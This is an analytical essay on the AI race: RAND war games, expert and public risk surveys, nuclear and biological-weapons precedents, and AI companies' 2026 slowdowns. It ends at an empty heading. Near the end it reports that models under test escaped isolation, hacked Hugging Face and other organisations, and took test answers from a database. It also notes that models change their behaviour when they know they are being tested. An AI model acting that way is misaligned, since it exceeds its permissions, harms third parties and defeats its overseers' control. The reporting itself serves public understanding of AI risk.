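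RAND runs a larger series called Infinite Potential. RAND's Rich Girven counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios, with policymakers, researchers, technologists and business leaders. In a typical two-hour session, 10 to 16 people act as the American president's senior security advisers. They discuss a crisis, hear how it has developed, and discuss it again.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to the question of racing. The players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on building artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. They then hear that a leading American company says it has achieved AGI itself and wants the government's support.

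Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who believed that the first side to build such a system would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action and wanted to bypass normal government procedures to take it.

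The worried players were applying a risk discount, but they seem to have been worried before the game began. The briefing, as Predd and colleagues summarise it, covered Chinese spending and an American breakthrough and did not include a loss of control. People who worry about AI may also trust China more or be more inclined to negotiate in general, so the game does not show that a warning would have changed anyone's mind. Predd and colleagues also do not say how many players took each side.

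In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, people have already lost control of AI. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025, *Infinite Potential*) ran it four times, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

The game begins when a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and have begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

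The players' choice between cooperation and conflict depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Uncertainty about further attacks also pushed them towards more aggressive action.

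A loss of control could therefore bring rivals together or start a war between them, depending on how quickly they identified the cause. In the second half of the game, the designers confirmed that AI agents were to blame, but a real government might still suspect that China had released them. The players agreed on some measures that would help whatever the cause, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. They doubted that the United States could shut down the affected systems.

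The result is some evidence against Tan's view that a limited disaster would not persuade states to cooperate. But the players did not have to choose between slowing down and winning. They wanted China's help to contain agents that were already loose, and they could have cooperated on that while still racing to build a better system.

RAND's 2026 exercises deal less with the race than earlier ones did. In *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), the Viral Uplift scenario is about people using AI to create a biological threat, and the proposals include better disease surveillance and counterintelligence. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials acting as cabinet members. They faced criminals using a fictional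 government-backed model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. Both scenarios involve people misusing AI, so neither reveals much about how officials would weigh the danger of losing control against the value of winning.

All of these players knew it was a game, so they could recommend concessions to China without answering to voters, or an attack without anyone dying. RAND's designers also chose which dangers the players had to treat as real. An official who would dismiss a report of such dangers in real life had to accept it for two hours. Smith and colleagues say they deliberately emphasised loss of control because the potential harm is so large.

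RAND's players also faced no live opponent in these scenarios, because the designers wrote China's actions in advance. Players who proposed an understanding with China therefore never found out whether a Chinese team would have accepted it or used the time to get ahead.

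## What experts, officials and the public believe

RAND's players seem to have held different views about the danger of AI before the game began. Surveys can show how common such worries are and how large people think the risk is. But most measure only how likely people think a catastrophe is, and the decision to race also depends on how bad it would be and what decision-makers expect the rival to do.

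### What researchers and forecasters expect

The best-known figures come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The organisers repeated the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon".

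In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts read one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities over the next five years, and a 16.6% chance from competitive "race" dynamics. They thought pragmatic precautions could bring the risk from race dynamics down to 10% or less, but not the risk from dangerous capabilities.

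That study defines a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or something comparable, which is far short of extinction. "Dangerous capabilities" covers deliberate misuse as well as misaligned systems, so the 21.5% figure is not the chance of losing control.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses a much stricter threshold for catastrophe. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was, by 2100, to cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 2% if AI remains merely a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

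Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. This fits Katzke and Futerman's argument that a sudden jump in capability raises both the prize and the danger. If these figures were the chance of losing control, going first in the running example would be worth 78 under slow progress and 30 under rapid progress. The prize would have to grow from 100 to about 153 for going first to be worth as much under rapid progress as under slow progress.

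The same experts think a smaller disaster is much more likely. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. They also give a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031, which implies roughly a 16% chance by then. Tan doubts that a limited disaster would make governments more cautious, but they may find out well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

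### How wording and selection move the answers

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes one question from the 2023 survey, which asked researchers how likely it was that future progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it severely disempowered for good. The median answer from 1,321 researchers was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. People can therefore make the risk sound lower or higher by choosing which figure to quote.

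The 38% figure comes from a different question. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), researchers had to assume that AI could outperform humans at all tasks, then estimate the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction. This assumption matters because someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe overall, but only a 50% chance that anyone builds such an AI, must put the risk at 20% if someone does build it.

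Researchers' answers about timing are even less stable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that their median estimates differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about full automation of labour or machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. Researchers whose answers vary that much probably don't have a precise probability of catastrophe in mind either.

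Answers also depend on who is asked. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the 2023 question before hearing the speakers, but these people had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Forecasters in an earlier tournament cited by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%.

Prominent individuals' estimates vary more than the surveys' do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yoshua Bengio's is 20%. Amodei has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (September 2026) reported that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic saw a 10% chance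 that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade. That claim is more alarming than the low end of Amodei's range because it is about everyone dying, and within a set period.

Language models' answers are far more uniform, as they were in the race game. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to the 2023 question. The median was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models learned from human writing on the subject, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

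### Which beliefs make winning a losing bet

If the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10 and the loss from a catastrophe (D) is 500, going first has a negative value once the risk of losing control exceeds 15%. The table uses each stated probability as that risk, although the two match only roughly. It also shows how large D would have to be before winning stopped being worthwhile.

| Who holds the belief | Stated risk | Value of going first when D = 500 | D at which the value is zero |
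|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Under 0.01% | About 90 | About 900,000 or more |
| Median panel expert, slow progress | 2% | 78 | 4,400 |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | 5% | 60 | 1,700 |
| Median panel expert, rapid progress | 10% | 30 | 800 |
| Anthropic safety researcher | 10% | 30 | 800 |
| Mean of AI researchers, 2023 | 16.2% | −7 | 456 |
| Bengio | 20% | −30 | 350 |
| Amodei, top of range | 25% | −60 | 260 |
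| Yampolskiy | 99.9% | −509 | Negative even if D is zero |

At D = 500, winning is still a good bet for the median researcher and a slightly bad one for a hypothetical researcher with the mean view. But the last column matters more. A researcher who puts the risk at 5% should consider winning a bad bet if a catastrophe would be more than 17 times as bad as the prize is good. Many people would say that human extinction is far more than 17 times as bad. At 2%, the catastrophe would have to be 44 times as bad, and some would say that extinction is.

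People who agree on the probability can therefore still disagree about whether to race. If D were 1,000, the break-even risk would be about 8%, and the 38% to 51% of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance would all expect a net loss from winning. The figures above don't show what value of D those researchers have in mind. For LeCun, hardly any value of D would matter.

The stated probabilities are too low as estimates of the risk of losing control if they include futures in which nobody builds superintelligence, and too high if they include wars or terrorism that people carry out with obedient AI. Roussel and colleagues' 15% modelling assumption has the same weakness because it draws on surveys that mix several kinds of disaster.

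### Officials and Chinese experts

These surveys provide little evidence about the views of the people who would decide whether a country races. None was designed to sample legislators or national security officials. The Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2036* surveyed leading geostrategists in autumn 2025. Some worked in government, but others worked at think tanks, universities, charities and private companies, so the overall results are a poor guide to what officials think. RAND's war games included officials but were not surveys of their beliefs.

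The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University surveyed and interviewed dozens of senior experts about the external risks facing China in 2026. They ranked technological decoupling and "systemic containment" by the United States third of ten risks, and AI-enabled cyberattacks eighth. Loss of control of AI was not on the list.

The experts' concern about cyberattacks touches on loss of control. The centre's report says AI systems may approach the ability to improve themselves within the year. It also warns that difficulty in identifying attackers raises the risk of retaliation. Something close to this happened in RAND's Robot Insurgency game. But the report attributes the attacks to states, criminals and other organisations, not to AI systems acting for themselves.

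This is weak evidence that Chinese experts dismiss the danger, because the centre asked about threats from abroad in a single year, so an accident in a Chinese laboratory would not count. It is better evidence of how they view the consequences of holding back. An expert who ranks American containment above AI attacks, and who worries that early American breakthroughs in robotics would put pressure on Chinese industry, has a strong reason to want China to keep up, whatever they think of superintelligence.

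### What the American public would trade

American polls provide much more evidence about trade-offs. When Fox News asked registered voters to choose between two approaches to AI in December 2025, eight in ten preferred a careful approach that manages potential risks to the United States, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). This comes close to asking voters whether AI's risks make winning the race less worthwhile, but a respondent could choose caution while assuming that the United States would stay ahead anyway.

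Another widely quoted figure does not take a rival into account. Roussel and colleagues report that 64% of Americans believe superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The figure comes from polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, though Roussel and colleagues say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated it. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also found in its polling that majorities considered the benefits of superhuman AI a good reason to develop it and the risks a good reason not to. People who knew more about AI were more likely to find the risks persuasive.

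Several pollsters returned to the subject in September 2026, after warnings about rogue AI agents:

- **Safety or innovation:** Asked which they prioritised most, 76% of 1,007 likely voters chose safety and 12% innovation, according to *Trump and AI*. Among Republicans, 73% chose safety.
- **Standards that slow AI down:** In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported making developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Only 9% were opposed.
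- **Stopping or slowing:** Quinnipiac also offered four options for what American companies should do. Thirty percent wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.
- **The current pace:** Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of 2,140 adults thought so and 8% thought it was too slow. The match with the 64% on superintelligence is a coincidence.

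The last of these polls also asked about government priorities one at a time. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults considered it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Respondents could rate both highly, so the poll shows which goal more people value, but not how much of one they would give up for the other.

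Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from uncontrolled AI is rising, citing, among other evidence, a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Concern has probably grown, but the true increase may be much smaller than 30 points because "could potentially threaten" is easier to agree with than "causing extinction".

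Only part of this concern is about losing control. Quinnipiac found that 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. A voter who fears a misaligned system has a reason to favor slowing down, but one who fears a hostile government using AI may want the United States to win the race.

Voters also have no obvious way to turn their caution into policy. In Labow's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. A president who keeps racing risks little politically if worried voters see no better alternative.

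### Why believing in the danger is not the same as discounting for it

Most respondents never have to choose between slowing down and staying ahead in the race. A member of the public who supports slowing down gives up no revenue, and a professor who puts the risk at 20% isn't building a superintelligence that they would have to delay. Actions that require a sacrifice are more informative. ABC News reports that an Anthropic researcher gave up his job in September 2026 to protest what he considered reckless safety risks.

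Even powerful people who think the risk is alarming may race because of what they expect others to do. At a 25% risk, the top of Amodei's range, winning is worth −60 in the running example. But if a rival is equally likely to lose control, going first is still better than holding back if there is more than a 48% chance that the rival deploys anyway. At a 16.2% risk, the 2023 researchers' mean estimate, that threshold falls to about 9%. As in Tan's model, the risk must exceed 90% for going first to look worse whatever the rival does. Few people outside the most pessimistic camp put the risk that high.

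A survey could get closer to measuring the discount by varying the risk of losing control and the rival's behavior separately. Researchers could tell some officials that the risk is 5% and others that it is 25%, tell half of each group that China has verifiably stopped, and ask all of them whether to proceed. If the higher risk reduced support for racing only among officials told that China had stopped, that would strongly support the trust-dilemma models. If the higher risk made no difference, whatever officials were told about China, they would not be applying a discount.

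Their answers would still be hypothetical, and people can know a risk precisely without acting on it. Fernández Domingos and Han's volunteers knew the odds and had money at stake, yet a much higher risk barely changed how often they chose Unsafe.

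## How earlier leaders treated weapons that might destroy their owners

Leaders have already had to decide what to do about weapons that might kill the side that used them. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would risk losing control of AI. They quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggest that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative is falling behind a rival.

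Three precedents give this prediction only limited support. Leaders and scientists worried that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, that nuclear war would ruin the climate, and that biological weapons would infect the side that released them. They seldom quantified the danger, and it did not lead them to give up any weapon they thought they needed.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

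By 1942, physicists working on the American atomic bomb were asking whether its heat could start nuclear fusion in nitrogen in the air or hydrogen in the sea. If the reaction spread, it would destroy all life on Earth. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to discuss the possibility with Arthur Compton, another leader of the project. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that the physicist Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Edward Teller's calculations, which had caused the scare. Bethe later said he would not have bothered to make Oppenheimer's trip.

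Such a fire can spread only if the reactions release energy faster than the hot air loses it. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin calculated both rates, deliberately exaggerating the danger wherever the physics was uncertain. They still found that the air would lose more energy through radiation than it gained. In their summary, reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they add that only a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres could heat enough air to the necessary temperature. Even then, energy lost through Compton scattering would stop the reaction.

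The three physicists wrote their report in 1946, after the first nuclear test, but their colleagues had reached the same conclusion before the test. The three still recommended more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental evidence. After the war, Bethe told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. In the 1970s he went further and called it "simply impossible".

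Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether it would wipe out life on Earth. In Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe recalls that he was completely certain it would not, and that he worried only that a part he had helped design would fail. The scientists had put some effort into calculating the risk, but they did not have to choose between building the bomb and protecting life on Earth.

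### Compton's limit

In 1959, the writer Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in a magazine. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. He also told her it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated the figure in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition had never been a matter of probability.

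Bethe's reply rules out the calculated chance. Compton could still have had a limit in mind, but the evidence that he set one at the time is weak. Buck published her account 14 years after the test, and a result just under the limit looks suspiciously neat. The 1946 report compares energy gains with losses and gives no probability of disaster. The figure is better evidence of the risk Compton later considered reasonable than of a rule the project followed.

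Even so, the limit is far stricter than a double-digit risk. Suppose that holding back means certain defeat, and going ahead prevents defeat unless it causes a catastrophe. A person who is only just willing to accept a given risk must then hold the following view of the two outcomes:

| Highest risk accepted | How many times worse than defeat the catastrophe is |
|---|---|
| Three in a million | About 333,000 |
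| 1% | 100 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 25% | 4 |

The ratios are lower if defeat is uncertain. An official who thinks holding back carries only a 10% chance of defeat, and accepts a 10% risk of extinction to avoid it, is treating extinction as no worse than defeat. Compton's limit is less extreme than it looks, because with about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, even without counting future generations.

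Compton's remark about the Nazis also leaves out that if an American bomb could ignite the atmosphere, a German one could too, so stopping the American project would have saved the world only if Germany also stopped or failed. German leaders had heard of a similar danger. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise that a nuclear reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the thought of the Earth becoming "a glowing star". But according to Inside Science, Germany largely gave up on a bomb by 1942 mainly because of logistics.

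The Americans kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany surrendered in May 1945, when they were no longer racing a German bomb project. This is weak evidence of how much risk they would accept, because they no longer believed the bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

### A first strike that needs no retaliation

Nobody could rule out nuclear winter with a similar calculation. In December 1983 Carl Sagan and four colleagues published a study known as TTAPS, after their initials. They argued that smoke from burning cities and dust from explosions would block sunlight and cool the Earth. In their main scenario, a 5,000-megaton war kept land temperatures below freezing for about three months.

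The Harvard Crimson wrote in 1984 that even a first strike limited to military targets could destroy the attacker's own harvests. Sagan said in a lecture that the attacked nation "need not lift a finger" for the aggressor to suffer. The climate scientists Alan Robock and Owen Toon later called this "self-assured destruction."

In the earlier nuclear example, a first strike broke even at a prize of 137.5. If any large attack causes a nuclear winter, with a loss of 500 for the attacker, disarming the enemy no longer protects the attacker. Even an attacker certain to destroy every enemy missile would need a prize of 510 to break even. But as in Tan's model of a shared catastrophe, a government convinced that the enemy is about to launch has no reason to hold back because of the winter.

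Newer climate models have made the threat look more serious. Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, report that the American and Russian arsenals could still produce 150 million tonnes of soot, enough to bring freezing summers to much of the Northern Hemisphere and affect the climate for more than a decade. A war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs could cool the world by more than 1°C. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2023), in *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk*, accept the basic mechanism but stress that scientists still disagree about how much would burn and how much smoke would reach the stratosphere, which could determine whether the winter would be severe or barely noticeable.

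### How Washington and Moscow responded

*The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger 1985), the secretary of defense's report to Congress, gave the official American response to nuclear winter. It described possibilities ranging from no long-term effect to months of freezing temperatures. One study of wildfires, part of the Defense Department's research, had found 30 to 300 times less smoke than the comparable TTAPS estimate. Weinberger concluded that American policy on deterrence, arms control and missile defence remained "fundamentally sound", and that the government did not yet know enough to choose measures specifically against nuclear winter.

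Weinberger also rejected the idea that the United States could relax because nuclear winter would deter Moscow. Americans could not be sure that Soviet leaders expected a nuclear winter, or that this expectation would influence them in a crisis. He wanted all the nuclear powers to share an understanding of the danger, but he regarded Soviet statements about it as propaganda.

The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984) reports that Soviet officials publicly called the effects of nuclear winter certain and severe, while Soviet scientists privately admitted substantial doubts. The agency did not know what Soviet leaders believed. It expected no change in Soviet nuclear policy, partly because the science was not yet convincing and partly because Soviet leaders saw no response in American weapons programmes. Each government could therefore point to the other's inaction.

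The CIA also predicted that Soviet officials would demand a standard of proof that scientists probably could not meet. Accepting the theory would have required the officials to rethink their strategy, which relied on massive strikes launched before the enemy could attack. Such strikes would cause the most smoke. Yet the Soviet Union had a special reason for concern, because winds could carry smoke from America and Europe to its territory faster than they carried Soviet smoke to America.

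### Whether fear of nuclear winter reduced the arsenals

Robock and colleagues argue that research on nuclear winter helped end the nuclear arms race. They quote President Ronald Reagan, who said in February 1985 that a nuclear war could "wipe out the earth as we know it". The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that the research had been "a great stimulus" to act. The world's nuclear arsenal has shrunk by more than a factor of six since the arms race ended.

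Scouras and colleagues find little evidence from the time that the prospect of nuclear winter caused the Soviet cuts. They say no nuclear state appears to have changed its war plans because of it, and they attribute smaller arsenals and less powerful warheads to better accuracy, arms control and the end of the Cold War.

Their explanation fits the record better. According to Weinberger, the United States had cut its number of weapons by about 30% and their total explosive power by nearly three-quarters over roughly two decades, mostly before anyone had heard of nuclear winter. Researchers proposed new targeting rules to limit the smoke, but *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, a late Cold War article, notes that the Pentagon had not adopted them. It also says American plans still called for attacking cities, although Weinberger had told Congress that American strategy did not target civilians.

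The size of today's arsenals also counts against the theory. Sagan wanted to reduce the world's stockpile to between 500 and 2,000 warheads, so that a nuclear winter would be impossible. About 13,000 remained in 2022. Leaders who mainly wanted to prevent nuclear winter would have had good reason to keep cutting.

Fear of nuclear winter may still have made Reagan and Gorbachev more eager to negotiate, even if it barely affected targeting plans. Robock and colleagues go further and say that awareness of the danger has prevented the use of nuclear weapons. But hardly anyone knew about nuclear winter between 1945 and 1983, and no country used nuclear weapons in war during those years either.

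States without nuclear weapons responded more strongly. At conferences in 2013 and 2014, many of their diplomats learned that a distant nuclear war could starve their own people. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. None of the nine nuclear powers had ratified it by 2023. The states that voted for the ban would suffer much of the harm from a nuclear war, but they had no nuclear weapons to give up.

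### The disadvantage of being more afraid

Scouras and colleagues offer a strategic explanation for American indifference to nuclear winter. If a government visibly fears nuclear winter, its enemy may expect it to hesitate before retaliating, which makes an attack less risky. The enemy may also take greater risks in a crisis, expecting the more worried government to back down. Each side therefore benefits if only the other is afraid.

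Shared fear of nuclear winter should make a large nuclear war less likely, but it could make a small one more tempting, because leaders who believe both sides are afraid may expect a limited exchange to stay limited.

Visible fear is also a disadvantage in an AI race if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, because a rival can exploit that fear by racing ahead alone. In a trust dilemma, the rival finds it reassuring. Governments that think about AI as they thought about nuclear deterrence may hide their fear even when showing it would help both sides.

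### Biological weapons and blowback

The CIA suggested that concern about nuclear winter could lead the Soviet Union to put more emphasis on biological weapons. Fear of nuclear winter could therefore have increased the risk of a biological catastrophe. The Soviet Union already had an enormous secret biological weapons programme, despite joining a treaty against such weapons.

The United States abandoned its biological weapons in November 1969. President Richard Nixon said they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. An attacker could not be sure that a contagious disease would spare its own soldiers, allies or citizens, a danger known as blowback.

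American officials also doubted the weapons were much use. Germs take days to make people ill, and wind and sunlight can ruin an attack. The United States could deter a biological attack with its nuclear weapons, and it did not want to encourage poorer countries to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction. It destroyed its stockpile without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same.

This is the clearest of the three cases in which a government gave something up partly because it feared losing control. But the government gave up little, and nobody had to name an acceptable level of risk. In the running example, with a prize of 12, a 1% chance of losing 500 lowers the value of going ahead from 2 to about −3. With a prize of 100, going ahead is still worth 84 at the same risk. So a modest fear of losing control can stop a government from pursuing a weapon of doubtful value, yet have almost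 no effect on its pursuit of superintelligence.

The American example did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but provides for no routine inspections. It then expanded its programme under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Its scientists worked on plague and smallpox, which spread from person to person and could have spread back to Soviet cities.

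In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the biological weapons programme continued despite this warning until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992. This supports Tan's doubt that a limited disaster would lead to restraint. However, anthrax rarely passes between people, so the leak was far from a runaway epidemic.

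Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who moved to the United States in 1992, said he had believed the Americans were still running an offensive programme too. The American renunciation was genuine and public, but without inspections he did not believe it. In the AI models' terms, the United States had stopped, but Soviet officials such as Alibek still thought its deployment probability, r, was high.

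### A risk that nobody can calculate away

No leader in these cases knowingly accepted a double-digit chance of destroying their own country to have a weapon. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 comes closer. Rendall and colleagues cite it as a time when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a rival's strategic gain, and President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. But Kennedy could reconsider as the crisis developed, and he made concessions, whereas a developer that had lost control of a superintelligence would have no chance to reconsider.

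The comparison with atmospheric ignition fails at the most important point, because AI researchers have no equation that rules out a misaligned superintelligence. Physicists could exaggerate every uncertain quantity and still show that the fire would go out. Even a risk of 0.01%, near the bottom of AI researchers' range of estimates, is 33 times Compton's limit. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

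Experiments may not settle the matter either, because advanced AI models, unlike nitrogen, can often tell when researchers are testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. Rendall and colleagues also worry that governments would become complacent if an early system appeared to be aligned. They compare this to nuclear deterrence, which states treat as permanently reliable because it has not failed so far.

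Biological weapons are a poor guide to AI for different reasons. Nixon could give them up because nuclear weapons served the same purpose better, but a government that thinks superintelligence would be decisive has no substitute for it. Biological weapons also earned no money, while AI companies already sell the systems they are racing to improve.

Nuclear winter is the closest parallel, since the danger was plausible and experts could neither confirm nor rule out the worst outcomes. Officials kept their policy and asked for more research. They could wait for better evidence because the danger came from using the weapons, which they hoped never to do. With AI, the danger can grow while the research continues, as developers build and deploy more capable systems.

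Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine officials deciding that a double-digit risk is better than defeat. The response to nuclear winter suggests that officials could run such a risk without making that decision. They could say, as Weinberger did in 1985, that the evidence is too uncertain to justify changing course.

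## What AI companies have done

The heads of the leading AI companies have admitted danger much more readily than American officials did over nuclear winter, but they kept racing after signing the 2023 statement on extinction risk. They often explained that a less careful rival would otherwise win. Anthropic, as quoted in Lawfare, calls its work "a calculated bet". The company says that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others.

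Here a company describes the saviour premium itself. Its argument depends heavily on the word "regardless", which assumes that r, the probability that the rival deploys, is 1.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, promised to pause training if the company's safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Under the third version, if Anthropic is ahead in the race, it must wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Once it loses its lead, it may proceed without that argument.

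OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, has had a similar exception since April 2025. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the overall risk has changed, and it must announce the decision publicly.

Clauses like these limit how much a company will sacrifice. According to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a leader following Anthropic's rule would rarely wait longer than that. The rule would not require a company in second place to wait.

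### The slowdowns of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic called for developers to have the option of a verified slowdown. In July more than 1,200 employees of AI laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Neither step cost a company any time. The later ones cost more:

| Step | What the company gave up | For how long | Did it depend on rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of new models, and computing power for monitoring | Two weeks for the latest models, with no end date for the largest planned run | No |
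| Anthropic and OpenAI, September 12 | Some privacy, by agreeing to admit outside evaluators | Indefinitely | Anthropic's offer of access did not, but the proposed slowdown did |
| OpenAI, late September | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, and one partly trained model | Until it had tested its fixes | No |
| Anthropic, November 30 | The start of its next big training run, and the immediate use of new models in research | At least six weeks for the run, and 14 days for each new model | No |

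None of the actual delays depended on what a rival did. The delays were short, but the companies did more than their written policies would suggest.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The companies began to delay training after an incident at OpenAI in July. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They did this to get the test answers, which they took from a production database, according to the Chinese technology site 智东西's *突发！OpenAI下一代模型Astra项目生变* (2026).

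The attack changed where the companies say the danger lies. The models did their damage during testing, before OpenAI had released all of them, so delaying a product launch would not have been enough to prevent it. In August OpenAI argued that developing and testing models inside the company becomes riskier as the models become more capable. A company that accepts this argument has to slow training, which also slows its progress in the race.

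In September, Amodei warned against treating the attack as one company's failure, since less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He wanted every developer to act as if it had happened to them. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) notes that Anthropic's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. This weakens the old argument for racing, because if Anthropic were as likely as OpenAI to lose control of a system, it would gain no safety by winning the race.

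Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind about slowing down. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now calls models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and says an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In Tan's learning curve, this would mean that λ, the rate at which safety researchers learn, used to be close to zero and has risen sharply.

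Besides citing the attack, Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. Three days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had similarly argued that companies may need to slow down as automated research advances and monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

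### OpenAI stops twice

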